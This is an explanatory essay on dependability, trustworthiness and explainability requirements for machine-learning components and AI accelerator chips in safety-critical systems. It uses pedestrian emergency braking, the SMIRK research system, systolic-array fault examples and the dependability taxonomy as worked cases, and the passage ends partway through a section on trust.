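# Dependability, trust and explainability as requirements for AI in safety-critical hardware and systems

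## Machine learning in safety-critical systems and the chips it runs on

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or seriously damage property or the environment. *Testing and verification of neural-network-based safety-critical control software* (Zhang and Li, 2019) lists nuclear systems, aircraft flight control, cars, smart grids and healthcare as typical cases. Whether a program is safety-critical depends on how it is used, not on the technique behind it. A program that finds people in holiday photographs is harmless when it errs, but the same program is safety-critical when it controls a car's brakes.

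Engineers have put software into safety-critical systems for decades and have settled ways of justifying reliance on it. Machine learning changes what they have to justify, because developers collect examples instead of writing out the rules, and a training procedure adjusts millions of numbers until the program's outputs fit those examples. A system's ML component is the part whose behaviour comes from data in this way, meaning the trained model and the code that runs it.

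Automatic emergency braking stops or slows a car without the driver when a collision is imminent. *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), from the insurers' research institute IIHS, reports that twenty manufacturers have now fulfilled a voluntary pledge to fit it to nearly all vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds sold in the United States. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed giving major carmakers until September 2031 instead of September 2029 to meet a stricter standard, which covers pedestrians as well as vehicles ahead (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Preliminary tests of 2025 models had shown weaknesses at high speed and in low light, and the agency asked for data on cars that brake for no reason.

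### One camera frame, from lens to brake

Commercial braking systems are proprietary, so the clearest view of how one works inside comes from a research system. Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) built SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian braking system, and published the complete safety argument for its ML component in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*. SMIRK runs only in a driving simulator, and its developers warn against ever using it in a real vehicle. Its detector is several generations old, but the system is still a useful guide to how the parts fit together.

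Suppose the car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) and a pedestrian is standing on the road 45 metres ahead. The radar detects an object and measures its distance and relative speed. A few lines of ordinary code then calculate that the time to collision is three seconds. Any time under four seconds activates the rest of the chain, and the software fetches the latest image from the camera. The camera delivers ten images a second, so the car travels 1.5 metres between images.

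The image goes to the pedestrian detector, a neural network of the YOLOv5 family with 191 layers and about 7.5 million trained parameters. The detector draws a box around each suspected pedestrian and assigns it a confidence score. A score of 0.448 or more counts as a detection. A second trained network then compresses and reconstructs the image. A poor reconstruction suggests that the image differs from the training data, so the system discards the detection. Next, hand-coded rules check for physically impossible detections, such as flying pedestrians. If the detection passes these checks, ordinary code sends the brake signal, always at full power.

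The two networks do nearly all the arithmetic in this chain, and the great majority of it is multiplication and addition. A production car would typically do this arithmetic on an AI accelerator, a chip or part of a chip built to run neural networks.

### A systolic array with four cells

Each layer of a neural network multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products, and passes each total through a simple function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. *In-Datacenter Performance Analysis of a Tensor Processing Unit* (Jouppi, Young and colleagues, 2017), an account of an early Google accelerator, pointed out that reading numbers from a large on-chip memory takes much more power than doing arithmetic on them.

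Kung (1982) had described the remedy long before in *Why Systolic Architectures?*. A systolic array is a grid of small multiply-and-add units through which data flow in a regular rhythm, like blood pumped by the heart. Each number is read from memory once and then used in every unit it passes through.

*Analysis of Single Event Induced Bit Faults in a Deep Neural Network* (Jonckers, Vinck and colleagues, 2025) simulates a type of grid in which each cell holds one weight in place, inputs enter from the left and move right, and partial sums move down. The smallest interesting example has two rows and two columns. Suppose the top row holds the weights 2 and −4, the bottom row holds 4 and 5, and the inputs are 3 for the top row and 2 for the bottom row. The bottom input enters one clock cycle after the top input so that it meets the partial sum coming down from above.

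| Clock cycle | Top left (weight 2) | Top right (weight −4) | Bottom left (weight 4) | Bottom right (weight 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 2 = 6 | | | |
| 2 | | 3 × (−4) = −12 | 6 + 2 × 4 = 14 | |
| 3 | | | | −12 + 2 × 5 = −2 |

The columns output 14 and −2. In general, a column computes y = b + a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + …, where the a's are the inputs, the w's are the weights in that column and b is a constant from training (zero here). The empty cells in the table are free for other inputs, so the top left cell can start on the next set in cycle 2. An array of N by N cells takes 2N + B clock cycles to process a batch of B inputs, according to *Analyzing and Mitigating the Impact of Permanent Faults on a Systolic Array* (2018).

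The design by Jonckers and colleagues uses 8-bit whole numbers for inputs and weights, and 32-bit running sums to leave room for large totals. The chip then scales each sum back to 8 bits by shifting it to the right, rounding it and clipping it to the permitted range. A shift by one bit halves the results to 7 and −1. The next function replaces negative numbers with zero, giving 7 and 0, which become inputs to the next layer. Convolutions, which slide a small filter over an image, can be unrolled into the same kind of multiplication. Google's chip had a grid of 256 by 256 cells, and a matrix too big for the grid goes through in pieces.

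Rounding and hardware reuse both matter for safety. Developers usually train a network with high-precision numbers and round them to 8 bits for use, so the network in the car is not exactly the one that was trained, and testing one does not fully test the other. The chip also reuses the same few cells across layers and frames, so a defect in one multiplier can disturb many of the network's sums.

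### What the brake does, and how well

A functional requirement defines what a system must do. SMIRK's main one is to start emergency braking if, and only if, a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. A non-functional requirement defines how well the system must do it, or under what constraints. Borg and colleagues took eight such qualities from a standard list for software, added interpretability and fairness, and assigned each a priority. They gave reliability a high priority and interpretability a medium one. They gave security a low priority because the safety standard they were following doesn't cover deliberate attacks.

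Dependability, trustworthiness and explainability all belong to this second kind. Dependability is roughly the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust. Trustworthiness means working properly in a context, with grounds for believing so. Explainability means that a given person can come to understand a given aspect of the system from the information supplied. None of them is an additional function of the brake. Two detectors might give the same answer on a given frame although one misses one pedestrian in ten thousand and the other misses one in twenty. Or they might be equally good, but only one comes with evidence that it is. The distinction is a little less clear for explainability, since a demand for it often leads to a new function, such as a display or a log.

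To test a quality, engineers have to turn it into numbers. SMIRK's detector may miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, may produce at most one false detection per thousand images within 80 metres, and must place each pedestrian to within 50 centimetres. The team adapted most of these targets from earlier research and then checked that SMIRK could meet them. It did not derive any of them from a tolerable number of accidents. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) examines this gap and reviews earlier automotive work on it, including studies of pedestrian detection. One approach it discusses is a contract in which the ML component guarantees a stated performance as long as its inputs meet stated assumptions.

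### How engineers assure a conventional component

Assurance starts from hazards, which are situations in a system's operation that can lead to harm. SMIRK has two. It can miss a pedestrian, which is likely to be fatal, though the driver can still brake. It can also brake needlessly ("ghost braking"), which can be fatal too, and the driver has practically no chance to counteract it.

The risk determines the integrity level, which sets how rigorous development must be. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics, has four levels, and ISO 26262, its automotive counterpart, has a separate four, from A (lowest) to D (highest). Higher levels require more verification. Zhang and Li note that IEC 61508 highly recommends formal methods for the upper levels, which include mathematical proof that a system meets its specification.

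The work produces an assurance case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. An assurance case about safety is usually called a safety case. The argument breaks a claim such as "the brake is acceptably safe on this kind of road" into smaller claims until each one is supported by a test report, an analysis or a review.

For ordinary code, the steps in between are well understood. For example, SMIRK's specification requires an alarm when the time to collision is below four seconds. The design assigns that rule to one module, where a programmer implements it with a division and a comparison. A reviewer can go from the requirement to the line of code and back, which engineers call traceability. A tester tries 3.9, 4.0 and 4.1 seconds. Those few tests are strong evidence because anyone who reads the code can see that the same comparison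 governs every other value.

### Where learning breaks the chain

The same steps run into a problem when applied to the detector. Its specification requires it to identify pedestrians in all valid scenarios, but nobody can define "pedestrian" in terms of pixels, which is why the detector has to be trained.

The data fill this gap with whatever they happen to contain. In SMIRK, a pedestrian is one of eight simulated figures, and the only child among them is a boy. The written requirements cover upright people, so a person lying on the road is out of scope. Darkness, other traffic and a second pedestrian are also out of scope, because the team restricted the operational design domain (the conditions for which a system is designed) to a rural road in clear daylight with at most one person on it. This restriction was sensible for a first complete safety case, but it excludes the low light in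 which NHTSA found that current production systems struggle.

Data can be labelled correctly and still omit distinctions that matter for safety. SafeTRANS (2023), a German competence cluster for transport safety, gives the example of a database that records "pedestrian" without distinguishing adults from children. A system built on it might predict that a child at the kerb will watch the traffic as an adult would, when the child may run after a ball.

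Machine learning also breaks traceability between requirements and their implementation. Borg and colleagues drew up a matrix that links requirements to data. For instance, the requirement to find pedestrians of any apparent size leads to a demand for images at distances from 10 to 100 metres. This link is useful, but it stops at the images. Training on them sets the network's 7.5 million parameters, and no line of code or identifiable group of parameters represents "pedestrian". A code reviewer would find only general-purpose instructions for running a network, and the same instructions would detect traffic cones if the weights were different.

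Verification relied almost entirely on testing. Engineers who had played no part in training the detector ran it on 208,884 images that the developers had not used. On its own, the detector had a false detection rate of 0.21% within 80 metres, above the 0.1% limit. Adding the second network to filter out unfamiliar images cut the rate to 0.015%, but the filter also rejected real pedestrians. Within 50 metres, misses rose from 165 to 2,927 out of 92,592 images, or from 0.18% to 3.2%. This was still under the 7% limit, and the verification concluded that SMIRK met every requirement. The thresholds alone are not enough to judge whether this was a good trade, because that depends on how much worse it is to miss a pedestrian than to brake for one who is not there.

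The test counted a detection as false whenever the predicted box overlapped the true one by less than half. Many of these "false" detections were distant children with badly fitting boxes, and braking for them would have been right. However many images the detector passes, it has no visible comparison like the one in the time-to-collision code that would justify extending the result to untested images.

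Ranjbar, Raveendiran and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Systems Dependability in the era of AI*, attribute the difficulty to three properties of learned components: non-determinism, dependence on data and a lack of formal guarantees. Non-determinism seems the least important for a brake like this one. Zhang and Li observe that a network whose weights stay fixed after training acts deterministically, so it gives the same answer for the same image. Predicting its answer for a new image is harder. *A Local Agentic AI Framework to Generate Edge Case Scenarios* (2026) describes ISO 26262 as a standard designed around deterministic software and conditions specified in advance, and the second assumption fails for the detector.

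Conventional assurance still fits the radar code, the handwritten rules, the brake command and much of the chip. For the learned part, SMIRK's team followed AMLAS, a University of York method for building safety cases around ML components. The team needed 34 separate pieces of evidence and argument for one component under ideal conditions. AMLAS also deals mainly with development, as *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) points out, but a car keeps encountering new situations for years after it is sold.

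SMIRK's networks provide no explanations of their outputs, and its safety case was made without them. Other engineers think a safety case can hardly do without such explanations. Deciding between these views requires definitions of dependability, trustworthiness and explainability that are precise enough to tell whether a given component has each property. It also requires ways to assess each property in both the model and the chip it runs on. The two camps disagree about whether making a system explainable makes it more dependable or gives anyone better grounds for trusting it.

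## Dependability and its attributes

The usual vocabulary of dependability goes back to a committee that two professional computing bodies set up in 1980. Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) set out the vocabulary most fully in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*. They meant their terms to cover everything from single logic gates to computer networks with human operators, so they should also fit a neural network and the chip that runs it.

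A system's function is what people intend it to do, and its service is its behaviour as its users perceive it. A user can be a person or another system. For example, the code that sends the brake signal is a user of the pedestrian detector.

Avižienis and colleagues give two definitions of dependability. The original is the ability to deliver service that people can justifiably trust, where trust means accepted dependence. This definition requires grounds for trust, and an untested detector gives none, even if it would never miss anyone.

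The second definition is the ability to avoid failures that are more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. It is included because every real system sometimes fails, and the original definition doesn't specify how much failure is too much. In an earlier report, *Fundamental Concepts of Dependability*, Avižienis, Laprie and Randell also included outages longer than users can accept.

The two definitions can lead to different conclusions, as they do for SMIRK. Its detector stayed within the 7% limit on missed pedestrians, so by the second definition it is dependable in this respect, provided that 7% is acceptable. But that limit was not derived from a tolerable number of accidents, so the justification that the original definition requires is incomplete.

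### Five attributes

Dependability has five attributes. Availability is readiness for correct service, and reliability is continuity of correct service. Safety is the absence of catastrophic consequences for users and the environment. Integrity is the absence of improper alterations, such as a change to the network's stored weights. Maintainability is the ability to undergo modifications and repairs, which for a detector includes retraining. A system can have each attribute to a greater or lesser degree, and Avižienis and colleagues warn that some of them conflict, notably availability and safety.

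A car that never leaves its garage is safe but unavailable, whereas one that stops in traffic may also be unsafe. On December 20, 2025, a power cut hit about 30% of San Francisco, and more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*. At least three of them obstructed emergency services. One ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes, and firefighters on their way to two fires found the road blocked. Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation that its cars treat dark signals as four-way stops but sometimes request confirmation of the safest choice, and that a surge of these requests delayed the replies.

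Koopman and Widen (2024) had already raised this problem in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*. San Francisco's fire department had reported 74 cases of robotaxis interfering with its work, often because a car had stopped to avoid a situation it couldn't handle. Koopman and Widen argue that the automotive standards concentrate on crashes and overlook effects such as this interference. The 2004 definition of safety covers these effects better because it includes the environment, and therefore a patient waiting for an ambulance several streets away.

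An unreliable system is also not necessarily unsafe. A detector that brakes for shadows fails often, but whether it is unsafe depends on the traffic behind the car. The US regulator, NHTSA, opened an evaluation of Tesla cars in February 2022, after complaints about unexpected braking under cruise control or driver assistance rose from 99 to 314 in under two months. It closed the evaluation, which covered 695,000 vehicles, in July 2026, citing a low demonstrated hazard to drivers, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026).

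NHTSA lists 347 reported incidents, 24 of them with a crash or fire, in its investigation of Daimler trucks whose emergency brakes stop the truck for a wrongly identified object. It described the result as a hazard to other motorists and moved to a deeper engineering analysis. In May 2026 Hyundai recalled 421,078 vehicles that might brake unexpectedly, and NTD's *Hyundai Recalls 421,000 Cars in US Over Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports only four crashes linked to the problem, all of them rear-end collisions. A count of needless braking measures reliability, but to judge safety, investigators also had to find out what happened after the vehicles braked.

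### Reliability and availability in numbers

Reliability has a simple formula when the failure rate λ is constant, meaning that the chance of failure in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the device has already run. The probability of running for a time t without failure is then

R(t) = exp(−λt).

The mean time to failure (MTTF) is the area under this curve, which works out as 1/λ.

Chip engineers usually give λ in FIT, where one FIT is one failure per billion hours. A chip rated at 100 FIT has λ = 100/10⁹ = 10⁻⁷ failures per hour. Over 10,000 hours of driving, λt is 0.001 and R is about 0.999. In a million cars with this chip, about a thousand chips would fail over that period.

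The same chip has an MTTF of ten million hours, or about 1,140 years, though no chip lasts that long. The constant failure rate applies only to the middle of a chip's life, before it starts to wear out, so the MTTF is just another way of writing that rate.

Ranjbar and colleagues list the failure probabilities for the levels of ISO 26262. Level D allows 10⁻⁸ per hour (10 FIT), and level C allows 10⁻⁷ per hour (100 FIT).

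Availability also depends on how long repairs take. If MTTR is the mean time to repair, the long-run share of time in which the system is ready is

A = MTTF / (MTTF + MTTR).

A braking computer needs high reliability as well as high availability. Suppose one crashes once an hour on average and takes one second to restart. Its availability is 3,600/3,601, or 99.97%, but its reliability over a one-hour trip, the chance of completing it without a crash, is only exp(−1), or 37%. At 54 km/h, the car travels 15 metres without emergency braking during each restart.

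### From fault to failure

A failure is an event in which the service departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the actual, judged or supposed cause of an error. A fault inside the system is dormant until it produces an error.

*Overlapping Error Correction Codes on Two-Dimensional Structures* (2025) illustrates this with an AND gate, a circuit that should output 1 only when both its inputs are 1. If a defect holds one input at 0, the output is still right most of the time. It is wrong only when both inputs should be 1, and even then the system may reach the right decision.

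A similar defect could occur in the four-cell array from the previous section, whose top left cell multiplies 3 by 2. If the lowest input bit is stuck at 0, the multiplier reads the 3 (binary 11) as a 2 (binary 10) and returns 4 instead of 6. The column's total drops from 14 to 12, and the next layer receives 6 instead of 7. The fault stays dormant for any even input, because the lowest bit is already 0.

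Many errors never cause a failure. According to Avižienis and colleagues, whether an error causes one depends on the system's structure, especially any redundancy, and on its behaviour, since the system may overwrite a wrong value or never use it. The second column of the array shows both outcomes. Its correct total is −2, and the next function replaces negative numbers with zero. If a particle strike flips the lowest bit, the total becomes −1, and the next layer still receives zero. The strike is a fault and the wrong bit is an error, but no failure occurs. If the strike flips the top bit, which holds the sign, the total becomes 2,147,483,646. The chip clips this to 127, the largest value it can pass on, and the next layer receives 127 instead of zero.

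The chain repeats at the next level up, because the failure of a component is a fault in the system that contains it. A wrong number from the array is a failure of the array and a fault for the network, and a missing box is a failure of the detector and a fault for the brake. In principle, one could trace causes backwards for ever, asking why the programmer made a mistake or why the circuit broke. Avižienis, Laprie and Randell write that the concept of a fault "serves to stop recursion". A repair shop may stop at the broken chip, while a semiconductor physicist wants to know what broke it.

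For a camera that delivers ten images a second, the fault-error-failure chain must also account for how long an error lasts. Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, point out that harder braking can later make up for a single missed detection, while a persistent error leads to a collision. They therefore describe hazardous errors as patterns over time, such as the total duration for which the detector misses an obstacle.

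The car approaches a pedestrian at 15 metres per second from 45 metres away. If full braking slows it by 8 metres per second every second, it needs about 14 metres to stop. That leaves 31 metres, or time for about twenty images, before braking has to begin (ignoring any delay in the brakes).

*Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* treats each missed image as a random failure with a constant probability, much as one would treat a chip failure. At SMIRK's miss rate of 3.2%, twenty independent misses in a row would have a probability of about 10⁻³⁰. But the paper also describes a worst case, in which the detector misses the same object consistently. If something about a particular pedestrian causes the network to miss them, successive misses are hardly independent, and the 10⁻³⁰ figure does not apply.

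### Four means, and what each is for

Avižienis and colleagues sort the methods for achieving dependability into four groups. Two provide the ability to deliver trustworthy service, and the other two provide grounds for confidence in that ability.

| Means | What it does | Example for the pedestrian brake | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault prevention | Keeps faults from arising | Specifying which images the training data must contain | Delivers the service |
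| Fault tolerance | Avoids failures although faults are present | A second sensor that can compensate for the camera | Delivers the service |
| Fault removal | Finds faults and corrects them | Testing, then retraining | Justifies confidence |
| Fault forecasting | Estimates how many faults remain and what they will do | Estimating the miss rate on representative roads | Justifies confidence |

Fault removal belongs in the second pair because it is mostly verification, which produces evidence even when it finds nothing to correct. Correcting the faults it does find also improves the service.

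No group of techniques is enough by itself. Fault prevention is imperfect, so engineers also need fault removal. Removal misses some faults and can introduce new ones, so engineers also need fault forecasting and fault tolerance. The mechanisms that provide fault tolerance can contain faults too, so they also need testing.

Fault tolerance often works by replacing one kind of failure with a milder one. *Ensembling Uncertainty Measures to Improve Safety of Black-Box Classifiers* (2023) proposes a wrapper that withholds a classifier's answer when it looks doubtful, so that the system gives no answer instead of a wrong one. The wrapper also withholds some correct answers. SMIRK's filter for unfamiliar images makes the same trade-off. Withholding an output is safe in many systems, but in an emergency braking system it means that the vehicle doesn't brake.

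Avižienis and colleagues describe three limits on justifying confidence in a system. Nobody can fully check whether the conditions assumed in an analysis match those in the world. The specification that engineers test against probably contains faults. And for some attributes there was no accepted way at the time to calculate a probability, such as safety with respect to accidental development faults, a class that would include a gap in a detector's training data. Assessors therefore judge how a system was developed as well as what it does in tests.

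### A pedestrian in reflective strips

A chip can get every multiplication right while the network running on it still misses an unusually dressed pedestrian. Something close to this has happened on a test track. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) describes night-time trials at 25 mph with three 2023 car models and a dummy in various outfits. When the dummy wore reflective strips on its limbs and joints, much as road workers do, the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all. The Subaru Forester hit the dummy in only one trial of the whole study, and it had slowed by more than 80% before impact.

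More recent tests by the motoring organisation AAA found that the effects of high-visibility clothing ranged from better collision avoidance to a complete loss of detection, according to the AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving*. The brakes avoided 60% of night-time collisions in AAA's 2025 tests, compared with none in 2019.

The miss is a failure under the 2004 definitions. Avižienis and colleagues judge failure against the system's function, which is what people intend it to do. The written specification only describes that function. Service therefore fails if it breaks the specification or if the specification "did not adequately describe the system function". If the requirements never mentioned reflective strips, the specification contains the fault, and the manufacturer can't use the omission to argue that nothing failed.

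The error is also easy to identify. The system's internal picture of the road is wrong because it omits a pedestrian who is there, even though the chip computed the picture correctly.

The fault is much harder to identify. It might be in a specification that omitted reflective clothing, in a training set with too few examples of it, or in the network's weights, where it lies dormant until the strips activate it. All three fit the definition, because a fault is whatever cause people settle on. The training set is probably the most useful answer for the engineer who has to fix the brake, while an investigator may care more about who approved the specification.

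The strips themselves are a poor candidate for the fault, because a road worker in normal work clothes is part of the environment in which the brake is supposed to work. Avižienis and colleagues do recognise external faults, such as radiation or an operator's mistake. They define robustness as dependability with respect to these faults, and class it as a secondary attribute that specialises the main five.

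In machine learning, "robustness" has a broader meaning. *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning* (Burton, 2022) applies the term to small changes in the input, such as different lighting, sensor noise or deliberate manipulation. Some of these changes are external faults, and others are normal variation in the environment. Anyone claiming that a detector is robust therefore needs to specify which changes the claim covers.

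Under the second definition, one miss also doesn't make the brake undependable; misses must become more frequent or more severe than is acceptable. SMIRK's 7% allowance permits many individual failures. Such an average can hide a group that the detector nearly always misses, so Burton suggests limits on consecutive errors and on how errors are distributed across kinds of input.

### Functional insufficiency

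The car industry divides these cases between two standards. ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning behaviour, measured against the design intent. Koopman and Widen observe that this implicitly assumes a system is safe if it carries out its design intent perfectly. A network that runs as designed but misses a pedestrian doesn't fit this standard well.

ISO 21448 covers such cases with the concept of a functional insufficiency. This can be an insufficiency of specification, which is a gap or mistake in the requirements, or a performance insufficiency, which is a limit on what the technology can do. Either one can lead to hazardous behaviour when a particular circumstance, called a triggering condition, activates it. Czarnecki and Kuwajima give the example of a detector whose specified range is too short for the roads it will face, which is an insufficiency of specification. If the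 detector instead finds too few obstacles, that is a performance insufficiency.

Burton connects this vocabulary with the older chain of fault, error and failure. Limits in the training data or the model's design cause an insufficiency in the model. A triggering input exposes it, and the model produces an erroneous output. A safety-related failure follows if later checks don't compensate and the system can then act unsafely. The insufficiency corresponds to a dormant fault, and the triggering condition activates it.

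| Case | Fault | Error | Does the brake fail? | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A particle flips the lowest bit of −2 | The strike | −1 instead of −2 | No | ISO 26262 |
| A particle flips a stored weight, and the network stops finding pedestrians | The strike | A wrong weight, then a scene without a pedestrian | Yes | ISO 26262 |
| The chip works, but the network misses reflective strips | A gap in the training data | A scene without a pedestrian | Yes | ISO 21448, performance insufficiency |
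| The requirements left out people lying on the road, and the network misses one | An omission in the specification | A scene without a pedestrian | Yes, if the brake's purpose includes protecting them | ISO 21448, insufficiency of specification |

The two vocabularies don't match perfectly, because a functional insufficiency must contribute to hazardous behaviour, whereas a fault only needs to cause an error. A detector that misses pedestrians on the far pavement has a fault in the 2004 sense even if that could never harm anyone.

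ISO/PAS 8800, a newer automotive document on AI, extends this idea. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), it recommends deriving an AI system's safety requirements partly from functional insufficiencies found in operation. For example, if a brake missed reflective strips on the road, that failure would lead to a new requirement for its successor.

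### Attempts to revise the taxonomy

Other communities define these terms differently. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) adopts the definitions of ISO/IEC/IEEE 24765, a general software vocabulary. In that vocabulary, an error can be a human action, and a fault is the manifestation of an error in the software. This reverses the order of fault and error, so mixing the two vocabularies in a safety argument can easily confuse cause and effect.

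*TopoMap* (2025) reports Humbatova and colleagues' definition of a fault in a deep-learning component as an inadequacy caused by a human mistake in development or training. This definition works well for bugs, but less well for a detector that has a miss rate of a few per cent even though its developers followed the best available practice, since it isn't obvious that anyone made a mistake. The 2004 taxonomy also includes faults that result from deliberate trade-offs, and notes that people often recognise these as faults only after a failure.

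In *System Theoretic View on Uncertainties*, Gansch and Adee (2023), of the car supplier Bosch, argue more fundamentally that the chain from fault to failure is ambiguous for performance limits, because the root problem is what the developers don't know. They add uncertainty as a further threat to dependability and divide it into three types, which they explain with a model of two planets. Aleatory uncertainty is the spread of positions that a probabilistic model predicts. Epistemic uncertainty is imprecise knowledge of how mass is distributed inside the planets. Ontological uncertainty is a third planet that nobody had thought of. Reflective strips would be a case of ontological uncertainty if they had never occurred to the developers, and of epistemic uncertainty if the developers knew that they had too few examples.

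Gansch and Adee then apply the four means to uncertainty. Developers can prevent it by restricting where the car drives, tolerate it with overlapping sensors, remove it by observing cars in the field, and forecast how much remains before they release the product. Tolerance does little against unknowns such as the third planet, so Gansch and Adee put more weight on field observation. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) applies the same scheme to perception and points out that forecasting is especially demanding, because directly demonstrating the very low permissible failure rates would take an enormous amount of testing.

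The 2004 taxonomy already includes omissions in the description of the environment and a warning that test conditions may not represent reality. Gansch and Adee add a way to discuss the problem before anyone has found a particular omission. This seems useful because a developer can't remove a fault that nobody has identified yet, but can still keep the car off certain roads.

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) examines monitors meant to catch a neural network's mistakes during operation, using runway detection for landing aircraft as a test case. It keeps the 2004 taxonomy's classes of development, physical and interaction faults, but most of these faults don't correspond to any recognisable kind of image. The paper therefore introduces "data threats", which are inputs with the potential to make the network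 fail.

Some threats arise outside the conditions the system is designed for, such as fog for a system limited to clear weather. Others arise within those conditions but differ from the training data. A monitor for either kind will still miss some failures, because a network can also make errors on images that resemble its training data. Not every threat leads to a failure, and some faults don't appear in the input. For example, a flipped bit in a stored weight doesn't change the camera image.

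Nolte, Salem and colleagues (2025), in *What's Really Different with AI?*, dispute the sharp distinction that much of this work draws between AI and other software. They accept that some problems are specific to learned models, including the model's opacity, the adequacy of its data and large changes in output after slight changes in input. But they trace much of the difficulty to the open environment, in which developers can't foresee every situation whatever technique they use. A hand-coded pedestrian detector would have to deal with reflective strips too. We can't tell from the IIHS trials how much machine learning was to blame, because IIHS could not establish why the Honda and the Mazda failed, and its researcher David Kidd suspected that the moving strips had confused the sensors.

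## Trust, trustworthiness and trustability

The original definition of dependability rests on justified trust, so it is only as clear as the word "trust". *Exploring the landscape of trustworthy artificial intelligence* cites research that found more than 300 definitions of trust in different fields. *The epistemologies of trust* (2026) reports that "trustworthy AI" has no widely agreed meaning either, although governments around the world have made it a policy goal.

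The 2004 taxonomy by Avižienis and colleagues defines trust through the structure of a system, without reference to anyone's feelings. It begins with dependence, which is the extent to which system B's dependability affects, or would affect, that of system A. Dependence ranges from total, where any failure of B makes A fail, to none, where B cannot cause A to fail.

Avižienis and colleagues define trust as accepted dependence, meaning dependence combined with a judgement that its level is acceptable. A braking controller that depends on a pedestrian detector can't make that judgement, but the definition lets someone make it on the controller's behalf, in this case the engineers who connected the two. They might write the judgement into a contract with the detector's supplier, but they might also never think about it, or have no other supplier available. Avižienis and colleagues count all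 of these cases as trust, including the unthinking and unwilling ones.

They also propose measuring A's trust in B by the extent to which A lacks means of tolerating B's failures, since A needs no such means if it trusts B.

### A brake with and without a radar cross-check

Suppose a controller brakes when the camera's detector reports a pedestrian, and at no other time. If the detector misses 3.2% of pedestrians, as SMIRK's did within 50 metres, the controller fails to brake for 3.2% of them. Now suppose engineers add a radar cross-check that can trigger the brake by itself, and that it catches 90% of the pedestrians the detector misses (an invented figure). The controller then fails to brake for only 0.32%. In general,

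m(controller) = m(detector) × (1 − c),

where m is a miss rate and c is the coverage of the cross-check, the share of the detector's misses that it makes up for. The factor 1 − c is a natural way to put a number on the controller's trust in the detector. It is 1 without the radar and 0.1 with it. If dirt on the lens doubled the detector's miss rate, the camera-only controller would miss another 3.2 pedestrians in every hundred, and the controller with radar another 0.32.

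Tests have to measure the radar's coverage on the pedestrians the camera misses. A radar that detects 90% of all pedestrians may detect far fewer of these if whatever hides them from the camera also hides them from the radar.

SMIRK, by contrast, brakes only if radar and camera agree. This protects against a detector that reports pedestrians on an empty road, but not against one that misses pedestrians.

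| Design | Camera misses a pedestrian | Camera reports a pedestrian on an empty road |
|---|---|---|
| Camera alone | No braking | Needless braking |
| Radar and camera must agree (SMIRK) | No braking | No braking, unless the radar is wrong too |
| Either can trigger the brake | Braking in 90% of cases | Needless braking |

A controller can therefore trust the same detector completely in one respect and only partly in another. The design in the last row also makes the controller depend more on the radar, because a false radar alarm can stop the car without confirmation from the camera.

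1 − c measures how exposed the controller is, whatever anyone thinks of the camera, so it is arguably not a measure of trust. Engineers may leave out a cross-check because they have confidence in the camera or because a second sensor costs too much, and 1 − c is the same either way. That is probably an advantage for a safety analysis, since an assessor can work out the exposure from the design and some tests.

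In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI*, Ferrario and Loi (2022) discuss a similar idea for people, which they call trust as anti-monitoring. On this view, a doctor who checks every suggestion from a diagnostic program trusts it less than one who checks none.

### What makes a system trustworthy

Accepted dependence can be a mistake, so engineers also need a word for systems that deserve it. Kästner, Langer and colleagues (2021), in *On the Relation of Trust and Explainability*, define trustworthiness by two conditions. A system is trustworthy to a given person in a given context if and only if

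- the system works properly in that context, and
- the person would be justified in believing so, if they came to believe it.

A system must work properly to be trustworthy, so one that fails does not qualify, however impressive the evidence in its favour. Trustworthiness also depends on context. A brake that works properly on a rural road in daylight may not be trustworthy in a city at night. Kästner and colleagues leave "works properly" deliberately vague, but they note that meeting every written requirement might not be enough. Their example is a hiring system, which has to be fair even if nobody specified fairness.

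The requirement of justification excludes a system that works well but gives the person no grounds for thinking so. The person doesn't have to believe that the system works well. A brake is no less trustworthy if someone who has read a sound safety case still refuses to rely on it. Kästner and colleagues call such a refusal failed trust, and give the example of an elderly person who distrusts a navigation system despite knowing that it works very reliably. The opposite is unwarranted trust, as when a judge relies on a racist program to assess defendants.

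Whether trust is justified also depends on who is trusting. Kästner and colleagues suggest that a new system for detecting cancer might be trustworthy to the engineer who understands it in detail, but not to the engineer's friend, an oncologist with no insight into it. This seems too strict if it means that people must understand a system themselves. Most drivers will never read a safety case, but a driver who knows that a competent, independent body has examined the brake arguably has good grounds for relying on it. The definition leaves open how strong such second-hand grounds are.

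### Expectations, confidence and calibration

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC define trustworthiness more briefly in *Trustworthiness* (2022), as the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. Verifiability includes measurement and demonstration by objective evidence. The document's fifteen example characteristics include reliability, safety, security and transparency, but not explainability.

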